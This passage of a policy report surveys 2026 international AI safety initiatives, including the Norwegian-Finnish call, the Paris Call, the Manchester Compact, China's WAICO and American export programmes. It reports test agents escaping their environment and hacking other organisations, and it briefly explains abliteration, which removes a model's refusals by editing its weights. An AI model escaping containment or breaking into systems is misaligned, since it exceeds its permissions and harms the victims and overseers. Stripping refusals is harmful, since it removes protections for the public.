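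The embargo would also raise the price of memory and therefore the reward for breaking the embargo. If South Korea gave in, it would end at once, because the other members have little of this memory to withhold.

### Why members might leave or never join

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the plan an honest account of what stopping superintelligence from outside would take, but thinks it shows that such an effort cannot work. He describes a strategy that commits members fully with no way to back down, gives each member a strong incentive to defect, and asks politically very different governments to threaten an ally's digital infrastructure. He accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but considers using it "economically suicidal".

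The superpowers could pressure the coalition's members one at a time rather than defeat it as a whole. *The Long Peace That Isn't*, a personal blog by guywj, gives two examples. Washington has pressed the Dutch government since 2019 to restrict ASML's exports to China, and in 2025 Malaysia withdrew from an AI project using Huawei equipment under American pressure during trade talks.

One of the proposal's authors conceded in an online discussion that the first version had not dealt with this problem, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Those might hold a coalition together, but they would also make governments more reluctant to sign. A fund to compensate whichever member suffered most would be a better start. MIRI's draft takes the opposite approach to penalties and includes a process for orderly withdrawal, which makes joining less frightening but also makes it easier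 to leave.

The proposal's more basic reply is that members need to be convinced of the danger. A government that joined for better trade terms could be persuaded to leave by a better offer, but this would be harder if it expected even a successful American superintelligence to end its independence. This is plausible, but it means the treaty depends on a belief that few governments have shown they hold.

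Many middle powers would rather have a superpower as a patron. The companion paper calls this the "Vassal's Wager", since a country that backs a superpower has no recourse if the superpower wins and then ignores its interests. Chatham House, a British think tank, is more positive about the United Arab Emirates, which used its capital and energy to win privileged access to American models and infrastructure. It says that relying on American technology leaves the country "a valued partner, not a vassal state". Both could be right, because the Emirates are bargaining over today's AI, and their capital and energy might be worth much less to a country with superintelligence.

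Middle powers could also rely on weapons instead of the treaty. Forethought, a research organisation, advises them to secure access to frontier AI, build factories and robots, and keep the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. They would then try to ensure that any superintelligence refused to crush them. A critic of the treaty has argued that powerful weapons may cost less than an AI industry and don't require a government to share decisions with a coalition. Weapons would appeal most to governments that fear domination more than a loss of human control.

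The companion paper argues that nuclear threats are poorly suited to this problem. There is no clear point at which research becomes intolerable, and a country cannot carry out a nuclear threat gradually, as it can with sanctions. A superpower might therefore continue its research, assuming that nobody would start a nuclear war over a training run. Most middle powers also have no nuclear weapons, and acquiring them would create a new danger without addressing the risk of superintelligence escaping human control.

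Leicht also thinks the proposal could do harm even if no government adopts it. Americans would see foreigners trying to regulate their economy without their consent, and governments elsewhere would stop trusting safety advocates who asked them to sacrifice national interests. He would prefer middle powers to focus on defences against misuse. Such defences are sensible whether or not a treaty succeeds, but they offer little protection if someone builds an AI that nobody can control.

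ControlAI has since pursued national bans as well. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti calls for an American ban backed by an international policy that would begin with bilateral agreements. He reports that Alex Sobel, a British member of Parliament, introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to champion an international ban. Backbench bills seldom become law, but if this one did, Britain could enforce the ban at home without any coalition, and Google DeepMind's researchers in London would have to comply or move.

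## The 2026 appeals led by Norway, Finland and France

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development.

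None of these companies had meant to attack anyone, so governments could no longer treat dangerous AI only as a problem of criminals and hostile states. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a short appeal on 21 September, when many leaders were in New York for the UN General Assembly. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), contains separate demands for companies, governments and UN members.

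### What the September call asks for

The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. But only a government can make testing mandatory, and of the signatories, the European Commission comes closest to having that power. Canada has no comprehensive AI law, so its signature does not require Cohere to undergo any tests.

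The leaders also said companies should give "qualified evaluators" enough access to assess the risks. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that sending prompts to a finished product is not enough, and that evaluators should also be able to examine the model's internal workings, fine-tune it and read the developer's records of how it was built. Deeper access makes it easier to find hidden abilities, but it also increases the risk of leaking trade secrets. The leaders did not say how much access is enough or who decides which evaluators are qualified. A company could therefore claim to comply after letting a consultancy of its choice use the finished model for a few days.

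Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. Sharing reports takes little effort and would help everyone, but a government can share only what it knows, and few governments outside the EU require developers to report incidents. Most signatories would first have to introduce such a requirement at home, because without it they would mainly have press reports to share.

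The leaders also want countries in every region to have scientific expertise and access to trusted evaluation, and they do not want the gap in who benefits from AI to widen. These aims help explain why Kenya and South Africa signed an appeal about models that neither country builds. Kenya's safety institute mainly lacks computing power, but the signatories promised no money for it.

Finally, the call proposes that UN members build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. This is the most ambitious idea in the call, but "explore" is a weaker verb than those used for the other proposals.

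### Who signed and who stayed out

The first list has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The European countries are Norway, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia and Moldova. The others are Canada, Australia, Singapore, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The call remains open to other leaders. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the total as 21 countries. Another country may have signed by then, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice because its president and prime minister both signed.

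The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, Stanciuc reported. South Korea and Brazil are also missing from the first list of signatories. The home governments of Cohere, Aleph Alpha and G42 joined, but those of Mistral and Naver did not. The group is also weak in the chip supply chain, since it includes the Netherlands, home of ASML, but not Japan or South Korea.

Still, the signatories are more varied than a group of rich democracies. Singapore usually tries to keep good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said it had signed because the risks cross borders, and he wanted practical ways to involve more countries. The Emirates depend on American chips, but they could sign safely because the call commits nobody to a rule that would burden an American company.

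### What an international institution would need

OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in May 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA writes nuclear safety standards, helps countries use nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, and it began work in 1957 with both the United States and the Soviet Union as members, whereas Norway and Finland are starting without either of the leading AI powers.

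#### Setting standards

Setting standards would be the easiest part. IAEA safety standards are mostly recommendations, which governments can write into their own law. An AI institution could publish testing methods as recommendations too, and the network of AI safety institutes has already written some. A UN body would mainly add members, since the network has only ten. It would also be slower, because more governments would want a say in the drafting.

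#### Verifying what developers do

Nuclear inspectors can measure the material they monitor, whereas an AI model's weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. A state declares its plutonium and uranium, and inspectors weigh containers, take samples, attach seals and install cameras. They try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is eight kilograms.

Proposals for AI inspections usually start with chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggests having chips occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the weights they are processing. The developer keeps a record of the training run, and inspectors check whether the declared run would have produced the fingerprints stored on a sample of chips. They also need to know who owns the chips, so that a developer can't train a model on hardware it never declared.

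This works best for the largest training runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold for a frontier model, would take about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips 100 days at 40% of their peak speed. With cooling, the chips would use roughly 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would need only about 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, and would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre. Inspectors could therefore miss a follower's training run much more easily than one of OpenAI's.

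Counting chips would also not have prevented the break-ins that led to the September call, because those happened while companies were testing models they had already trained. An inspector would need the right to see test logs and incident reports to catch such problems, and companies guard these more closely than the size of their data centres.

The IAEA's history also shows the danger of checking only what a country declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site the agency had been inspecting for years. Governments agreed on stronger inspection powers in 1997, but they apply only in countries that accept them.

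Mauricio Baker is more optimistic in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He thinks governments could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear negotiators managed, provided they prepare in advance. They would need affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system that they could extend quickly once there was political support. Middle powers such as Norway, Finland and the Emirates could build the partial system without the United States or China by trying it in their own data centres.

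#### Convening states at a threshold

To call a meeting when AI crosses a threshold, the institution would need a definition of the threshold, a test for it and someone with a duty to report the result. It has no measure comparable to the eight kilograms of plutonium to use as a threshold. In a letter to the British prime minister published on 30 November, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute also said it remained "highly uncertain" about whether AI could outpace human control. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether such a letter justifies an emergency meeting of ministers from 190 countries.

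The first evidence would normally appear inside a company in the United States or China, so the institution would depend on those two governments to pass it on. A meeting also can't stop anything by itself. The IAEA's board can report a country to the Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. Iran's secret nuclear sites became public in August 2002, but the board did not report Iran to the Council until February 2006, a delay of three and a half years, which is a very long time in AI.

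#### Certifying governments instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues instead propose an international organisation that would certify countries whose rules and regulators meet a common standard, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national aviation authorities. It would not inspect individual companies. Members could ban imports of products that use AI from uncertified countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes barring uncertified countries from importing advanced chips, which would require American help because American companies design most of them.

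An import ban would cause middle powers the same trouble as the treaty against superintelligence, because members would have to give up American AI if the United States refused certification. They could start by rewarding certification instead, which neither superpower would have to agree to. If an international body certified Canada's testing rules, Norway and Singapore could accept Canadian results for a Cohere model without repeating the tests. Cohere would save money, and Canada would have a reason to write rules good enough to qualify.

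### What the signatories promised in Paris

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. They agreed on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, published in full in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The French presidency told reporters that this was the first such declaration to bring together commitments from AI companies, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). This claim is generous, since companies made firmer promises at Seoul in 2024, but in Paris companies and governments signed the same document.

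The signatories' first commitment is to create a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and build on the work of the safety institutes' network. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and create a shared public repository. If Cohere and Mistral published results in the same format, customers could compare them, which they can't do with the Hiroshima reports. But each signatory decides which of its results are too sensitive to publish.

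The second commitment concerns responsibility. Signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The promise adds nothing in a country with no such standards. Governments also recognise that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. That could matter a great deal to a middle power. If an agent built in California shut down a hospital in Oslo, Norwegian courts would need a rule for deciding whether the agent's developer, its user or both should pay.

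Developers promise to disclose their frontier models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing practices. The leaders who signed in September had asked for mandatory testing, so this is a clear retreat. OpenAI could probably keep its present arrangements.

Developers also promise mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This promise directly addresses the summer's break-ins and is more specific than anything in the Seoul commitments. However, it does little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

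In the Paris Call, developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's refusals. Someone using it compares the model's internal activity when it refuses with its activity when it complies, finds the pattern linked to refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. This needs much less computing power than training a model. Mistral publishes weights and Hugging Face hosts many altered models, so both companies could act on the risk, but they have agreed only that it matters.

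The third commitment covers reporting and early warning. Signatories will work towards a common way of classifying incidents, and will share timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI. They also want to share "precursor signals of serious harm", which could include near misses. The OECD's definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses, so sharing them would be an improvement. Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. But the signatories promised only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help, and have not decided who should receive a warning.

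### Who signed the Paris Call

The published lists of countries differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Dutch government's list, dated the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

These three may have signed late, since the declaration stayed open. But leaders from exactly these nine countries attended the meeting, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken*, so the Dutch government may have listed every country that attended, not just those that signed. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) still listed six countries on the evening of 10 November, so the shorter list is safer to rely on.

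The company lists also differ. Canada lists ten companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Italy's Domyn, Germany's Black Forest Labs, Japan's Sakana AI and the British video company Synthesia. The Dutch list leaves out Sakana. Some reports mention seven companies, but ABC Color gives that as the number whose executives attended. Canada also lists four civil society organisations, including SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, and Bengio's LawZero.

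The wording of the call differs between the versions governments published. According to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), participants agreed on the urgency of progress in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Dutch version also mentions verification, but the Canadian one doesn't. Canada posted its text almost an hour before the French presidency did, so it may have used an earlier draft. The difference has little practical effect because none of the three commitments sets up a way to verify anything.

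Five of the six countries on the Canadian list had already signed the September call, so France was the only addition. Macron had much more success with companies, persuading OpenAI and Anthropic to sign alongside Mistral and Cohere, although Google and Meta did not sign. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but neither the United States nor China signed.

The European Commission's absence is more surprising, because it had signed in September. dpa-AFX found no official EU representative on the French list of participants and asked whether Macron was bypassing the EU. If the Paris group writes its own testing framework without the Commission, which enforces the AI Act, developers may have to report the same tests in two formats, which would burden small companies most.

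### Whether the Paris Call has teeth

CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, thinks the Paris Call is too weak, Stanciuc reports. In 2025, CeSIA helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose supporters wanted governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. The Paris Call contains no common limit on risk. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

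CeSIA is mostly right. A company can meet many of the commitments by deciding that something is not "appropriate". Mistral's record on its Seoul and Hiroshima promises is also a reason for caution, and signing another pledge requires little of the company.

Macron's defenders could reply that a stricter declaration would have attracted fewer companies, and that governments can add penalties later. This reply has some merit. Under EU consumer law, a company can be acting misleadingly if it advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks a commitment in it. But this applies only if the commitment is firm and verifiable, and if breaking it could affect what consumers buy. The promise of shutdown mechanisms might meet these conditions, but a promise to support outside evaluation where appropriate almost certainly would not. A group that wanted enforceable promises could therefore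 begin by rewriting the existing ones more precisely, before trying to agree on limits.

### What Norway and Britain did next

Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway signed a statement on AI in Oslo. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers safety, computing, defence, research and international governance. Britain's AI Security Institute and AI Norway, the Norwegian government's AI centre, would share methods for testing models and knowledge of risks. The ministers committed only to "explore" these areas, and the statement creates no legal obligations.

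Norway helped launch the September call but does not belong to the network of safety institutes, where Finland is represented only through the EU. A working link with the British institute would give Norwegian officials access to people who test frontier models before release. They could then contribute to a testing standard instead of only asking others to write one.

Norway will also chair the Nordic-Baltic Eight, a forum of neighbouring governments, in 2027. All its members except Sweden and Lithuania were on the first list for the September call. The forum would be a sensible place to test a common incident form because it is small, its members trust one another, and several have tried sharing sensitive information about cyberattacks. But neither the September call nor the statement with Britain gives the chairmanship any task on AI.

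Britain has larger ambitions. In September its new prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 to negotiate a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that the agreement would be called the "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles for it:

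- people can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The middle two are close to what Norway and Finland had asked for in September, but Burnham's plan contains nothing like their international institution. He wants leaders to agree on the compact at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long to act. Britain's cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

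The G20 has an advantage over the Norwegian and French initiatives because the United States, China and India are all members. But it works by consensus, so any of them can block the compact. President Trump has dismissed international guardrails and claimed that AI needs only a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham will probably have to choose between a weak text that everyone signs and a stronger one for a smaller group. Norway and Finland are not G20 members, but a host can invite guests, as Brazil invited Norway in 2024.

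Britain has also decided to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). By waiting, Britain avoids writing rules that a later agreement might contradict. But Burnham is therefore asking other countries to require independent checks that he does not yet require at home. If the Manchester talks fail, Britain will have gone a year without an AI law while waiting for an agreement.

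Britain's best asset is its institute. The Associated Press puts the annual budget of the American equivalent at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of the British institute's. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other governments. Britain will also publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

King Charles has tried a gentler approach, inviting leading figures in AI to Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, helped the participants draft ten principles, which it announced on 4 December in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). One is that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" (Gulf News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil 10 principles*). Another is that prudence at the frontier is common sense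 (Khaleej Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026).

The principles are not meant to prescribe regulation, and a tester could not use any of the published extracts to decide whether a model passes. They attracted Google DeepMind, whose parent company had not joined the Paris Call. Its chairman, Demis Hassabis, liked that the initiative "looks beyond regulation". Companies find it easier to support a text that no one can use to check their work. The foundation named several large American companies among the contributors, but not Mistral, Cohere or Naver.

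### Which promises have an owner and a date

A promise is much easier to check if a named body must keep it by a set date. Very few of the promises made since September specify both a body and a date.

| Promise | Who has to keep it | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Publish details of new international standards for discussion | Britain's AI Security Institute | Before the next G20 meeting in Miami |
| Seek agreement on the Manchester Compact | Britain, as G20 president | 27–28 November 2027 |
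| Share testing methods between Britain and Norway | The two countries' AI bodies | No date |
| Provide channels for whistleblowers | Each government that signed in Paris | No date |
| Build shutdown mechanisms | Each developer that signed in Paris | No date |
| Publish test results in a shared repository | All the Paris signatories together | No date |
| Set up common incident reporting | All the signatories of both calls together | No date |
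| Explore an international institution | UN members together | No date |

Only the British institute's standards have a deadline that one organisation can meet by itself. Burnham can promise to present a compact to the G20, but he cannot guarantee that Trump or Xi Jinping will accept it.

Shared promises are the most exposed to free riding. If the repository is still empty in a year, each signatory can blame the others. An empty repository would also be one of the easiest failures to fix. Britain already coordinates the network of safety institutes, and Singapore runs a free testing toolkit. Either could offer to host the repository, set a date for the first results and ask Mistral and Cohere to submit theirs first.

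## What the United States and China offer instead

A government that signed one of the 2026 calls gave up very little and can still accept an offer from Washington or Beijing. Those offers include advanced chips, large loans and the strongest models, which a group of middle powers cannot supply for itself. Much of China's offer takes the form of an international organisation, while the American offers are mostly commercial.

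### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 but did not secure formal approval for it that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The home governments of Mistral, Cohere, Naver and G42 are not among the founders.

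By November membership had grown to 38, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Eight of the new members signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Vietnam, Iran, Georgia, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Dominica (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)).

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is meant to promote cooperation and global governance, and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry's account does not mention a governing council, voting rules or a budget, which would affect how much say Kenya or Brazil has relative to China.

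WAICO is still being set up. China's legislature was the first to ratify the agreement, on 6 November, as Beijing Daily reported. Russia's government accepted it on 18 November, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the agreement's effective date, though that date may apply only to the Russian decree.

#### What it says about safety standards

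Member governments have described WAICO's work slightly differently. Interfax reported that the Russian government listed WAICO's main functions as making technical standards more consistent, helping different systems work together and encouraging open-source development. Kazakhstan's summary, published by Zakon.kz, addresses safety more directly, mentioning common approaches to governance, standardisation and the safe development of AI, but only for civilian purposes.

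Neither summary mentions a test for dangerous abilities, a threshold or a duty to report incidents. A standard for exchanging data lets a Russian system work with a Brazilian one, but it does not show whether either would help someone build a weapon. The phrase "safe development" is broad enough to cover safety standards later, if the members want them.

China already has texts it could offer as WAICO's first draft, much as the network of safety institutes started from an American draft. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) lists a Chinese AI Safety Governance Framework among the documents that address loss of control. The Shanghai conference also produced an International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan, according to *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026).

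#### What members get, and what China gets

President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI research projects over five years, as well as training programmes, seminars and cooperation centres, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. This promise is far more concrete than anything the September signatories offered Kenya. Xi made it to developing countries in general, including members of the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, so a government may not have to join WAICO to benefit.

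It is harder to tell what members must give in return, because the governments' summaries list no obligations comparable to the benefits. China gets to host the organisation, will probably have the most influence over its technical standards, and may also gain customers. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, openly gave this last motive for his own country, saying that membership would help promote Russian products abroad.

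Chinese developers also offer open-source technology, which American ones mostly do not. Beijing's pitch to poorer countries relies on this difference, according to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*. A ministry that has downloaded DeepSeek's weights and has the chips to run them can keep using them after a quarrel with China, though China could still stop helping with the next model.

#### Members that also signed the September call

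Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, three of WAICO's founders, were also on the first list of signatories to the Norwegian and Finnish call. News.ru's *Россия и Китай вместе с 25 странами создали всемирный альянс по ИИ* confirms that South Africa signed up to WAICO. The evidence that Kenya did is weaker. It comes from a list in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed* on Supercar Blondie, a website better known for cars, although the list matches AsiaOne's regional totals.

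Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI (KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*). Two months later he signed a call for UN members to explore creating an international institution. The two positions are compatible, but if the UN discussion makes progress, China can reply that WAICO is already such an institution.

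The September signatories wanted verification, which is missing from the published descriptions of WAICO. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa are well placed to raise this objection. They could also ask both groups to use the same incident form, a modest request that would give a middle-power standard a route into an organisation that China leads.

### American supply chains and exports

Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg organised Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative. Fifteen countries had signed its declaration by June 2026, according to former State Department adviser Ryan Fedasiuk's essay *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026). Taiwan endorsed its principles through a separate arrangement. Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January, which suggests that a share in the AI boom can attract governments that agree on little else.

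Members of the coalition can offer whatever they are good at, such as Qatari capital or Filipino assembly. Fedasiuk, who supports the project, writes that a country that builds on American chips, cloud platforms and models joins an ecosystem "with switching costs that persist for decades". He presents this as a strength because it makes the coalition hard to break up. It also gives a government that might later want to insist on safety tests a reason to negotiate them before building.

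His essay contains no safety standard for models. He expects some partners, but not all, to cooperate on ways for citizens to check where content came from. The draft State Department letter that Brookings described would also make members choose between Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives". Until Washington enforces a rule like that, membership does not prevent a country from joining a safety coalition.

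The American AI Export Program offers a wider range of inducements. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, announced its details at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The Atlantic Council describes financing through bodies such as the World Bank and the Export-Import Bank, and a technology corps within the Peace Corps that would help foreign governments use AI in public services. The program also includes a "national champions" initiative to integrate partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology.

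The last of these could matter a great deal to developers behind the frontier. A company like Naver or Cohere might gain customers and computing power, but it would have less reason to join its peers in setting terms for the American companies it relied on. The United States has also included regulation in some bilateral deals. Its AI partnership with India covers "pro-innovation regulation", a phrase that an American negotiator could easily cite to oppose mandatory testing.

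Many partners worry that Washington could shut down their AI systems to force a diplomatic concession. The Atlantic Council, which wants the United States to keep its lead, considers the worry reasonable. It recommends combining American technology with allies' technology instead of selling a wholly American package. This would give partners some protection, but only if the parts they controlled were hard to replace.

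### The American-led safety coalition proposed at Evian

None of these arrangements is mainly about dangerous models. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind came closer to that focus at the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026, when they called for an American-led coalition to protect against AI risks. BetaKit, citing CNBC, reported that Carney agreed the United States could lead one.

That is a little surprising from the leader who had warned in January against negotiating alone with a dominant state, though a coalition is not a bilateral deal. American leadership would solve the largest problem with the September call, because OpenAI and Anthropic can ignore Norway but not their own government. But the United States would also decide what to leave out, and Canada could end up with a standard for keeping models away from China and nothing on loss of control.

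Carney has not relied on Washington alone, since Canada also joined the September call and the Paris Call. An American-led safety coalition would need a president who wanted to lead it, and Trump has dismissed international guardrails.

### Access to restricted models

Early access to models too dangerous for general release is probably the most valuable thing Washington and its companies can offer. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave a small number of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it claimed could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

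Defenders and attackers can both use a model that finds software flaws, so it matters who gets it first. A government with access can search its tax system for flaws and repair them before criminals have a comparable model. Other governments still benefit when Microsoft or Google fixes widely used software, but outsiders are unlikely to check software that a Peruvian ministry commissioned.

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) lists who had access by 3 June. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave access to twelve partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than forty unnamed organisations. American agencies and Britain's AI Security Institute also had access. The EU said Anthropic had offered it access after talks, and the company had reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system.

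OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and offered "trusted access" to verified security professionals. Most other governments and central banks had access to neither model.

Britain has the best-funded testing institute, and the Commission was about to gain the power to fine the companies. It is hard to prove that this is why the companies gave them access, but Chatham House sensibly advises other governments to study what persuaded the companies. If the reasons were expertise and market power, a coalition could pool both. Canada, Kenya and Singapore might get further by asking for access for one shared testing team than for three separate ones.

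However, the American government can overrule the companies. BetaKit noted that it halted an Anthropic release in the week before the Evian summit. Its export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody, including customers in allied countries. Good relations with Anthropic offered no protection, because the company had to obey the directive. Britain similarly lost early access to Mythos 5.1 temporarily in September.

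These episodes make access less valuable as a reward for loyalty. A country might give up a place in a safety coalition, or promise land and electricity for data centres, and still lose access to the model through a decision it had no part in. Such decisions also hurt the United States, since the June directive cut off American customers too. If companies got better at verifying nationality, Washington could more easily cut off only foreigners next time.

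American agencies may also get early access to new models. In June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily let the government test models for thirty days before release. Some companies had reportedly lobbied against an earlier version with a longer period. A month is long enough to warn allies about serious problems, so an American-led coalition could benefit its members if the US government were willing to share its findings.

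### Alignment or coordination

Chatham House reduces the choice to two paths. Under alignment, a country offers public data, energy, preferential treatment or something similar to the United States, China or one of their companies in exchange for access or infrastructure. Under coordination, middle powers share information and negotiate together. Chatham House argues that both are responses to weakness, but that only coordination gives countries any agency.

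The case for aligning with the United States or China is fairly strong. The next big advance in AI hacking will probably come from one of them, and a coalition cannot give its members a model none of them has. In a longer study, Chatham House adds that alignment is quick and can suit countries with urgent security threats or few technical staff. The United Arab Emirates, for example, became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre project.

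But an aligned country may have to accept its patron's standards and regulations, and it can lose access to the rival bloc's technology. Chatham House recommends that countries get written terms that guarantee access and specify when either side may suspend it, and that they have enough local experts to evaluate foreign systems. The experts are more dependable than the written terms, because a contract with Anthropic would not have overridden the June directive, while a trained testing team can still evaluate another supplier's model.

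Coordination has a better record in emergencies than its critics tend to acknowledge. Chatham House describes the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted English hospitals and infected more than 200,000 computer systems around the world. A young researcher stopped it by finding a kill switch. His discovery helped every country at once, whether or not it had powerful tools of its own.

The think tank therefore wants the network of safety institutes to share threat information and support cross-border rapid response teams. It also suggests joint groups with companies, which have an interest in keeping customers' trust and preventing widespread disruption. This would work well for warnings, but less well for finding flaws in advance unless a member with access to a restricted model was allowed to tell the others what it found. Britain is the obvious candidate for that role, but developers could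 make secrecy a condition of access.

Governments can also hedge, which Chatham House describes as using several foreign suppliers while building their own systems where independence matters most. Japan, for example, relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies but also funds Japanese-language models. Hedging requires skilled staff and can make every supplier suspicious. Still, countries that hedge may be the most natural members of a safety coalition, because they need comparable evidence about American, Chinese and European models and cannot count on any one supplier to provide it.

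Many governments already combine the paths, as the Emirates and Kazakhstan did by signing the September call. But if a coalition restricted imports or published critical test results, its members' patrons would have a reason to make them choose. A coalition that starts with testing methods and incident reports could delay that conflict, and would have more to offer its members when it came.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

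The United States and China also agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to reopen their official dialogue on AI safety, which had been paused since 2024, according to Chatham House. On 20 September, the day before Norway and Finland launched their call, senior officials promised further talks, The Straits Times reported.

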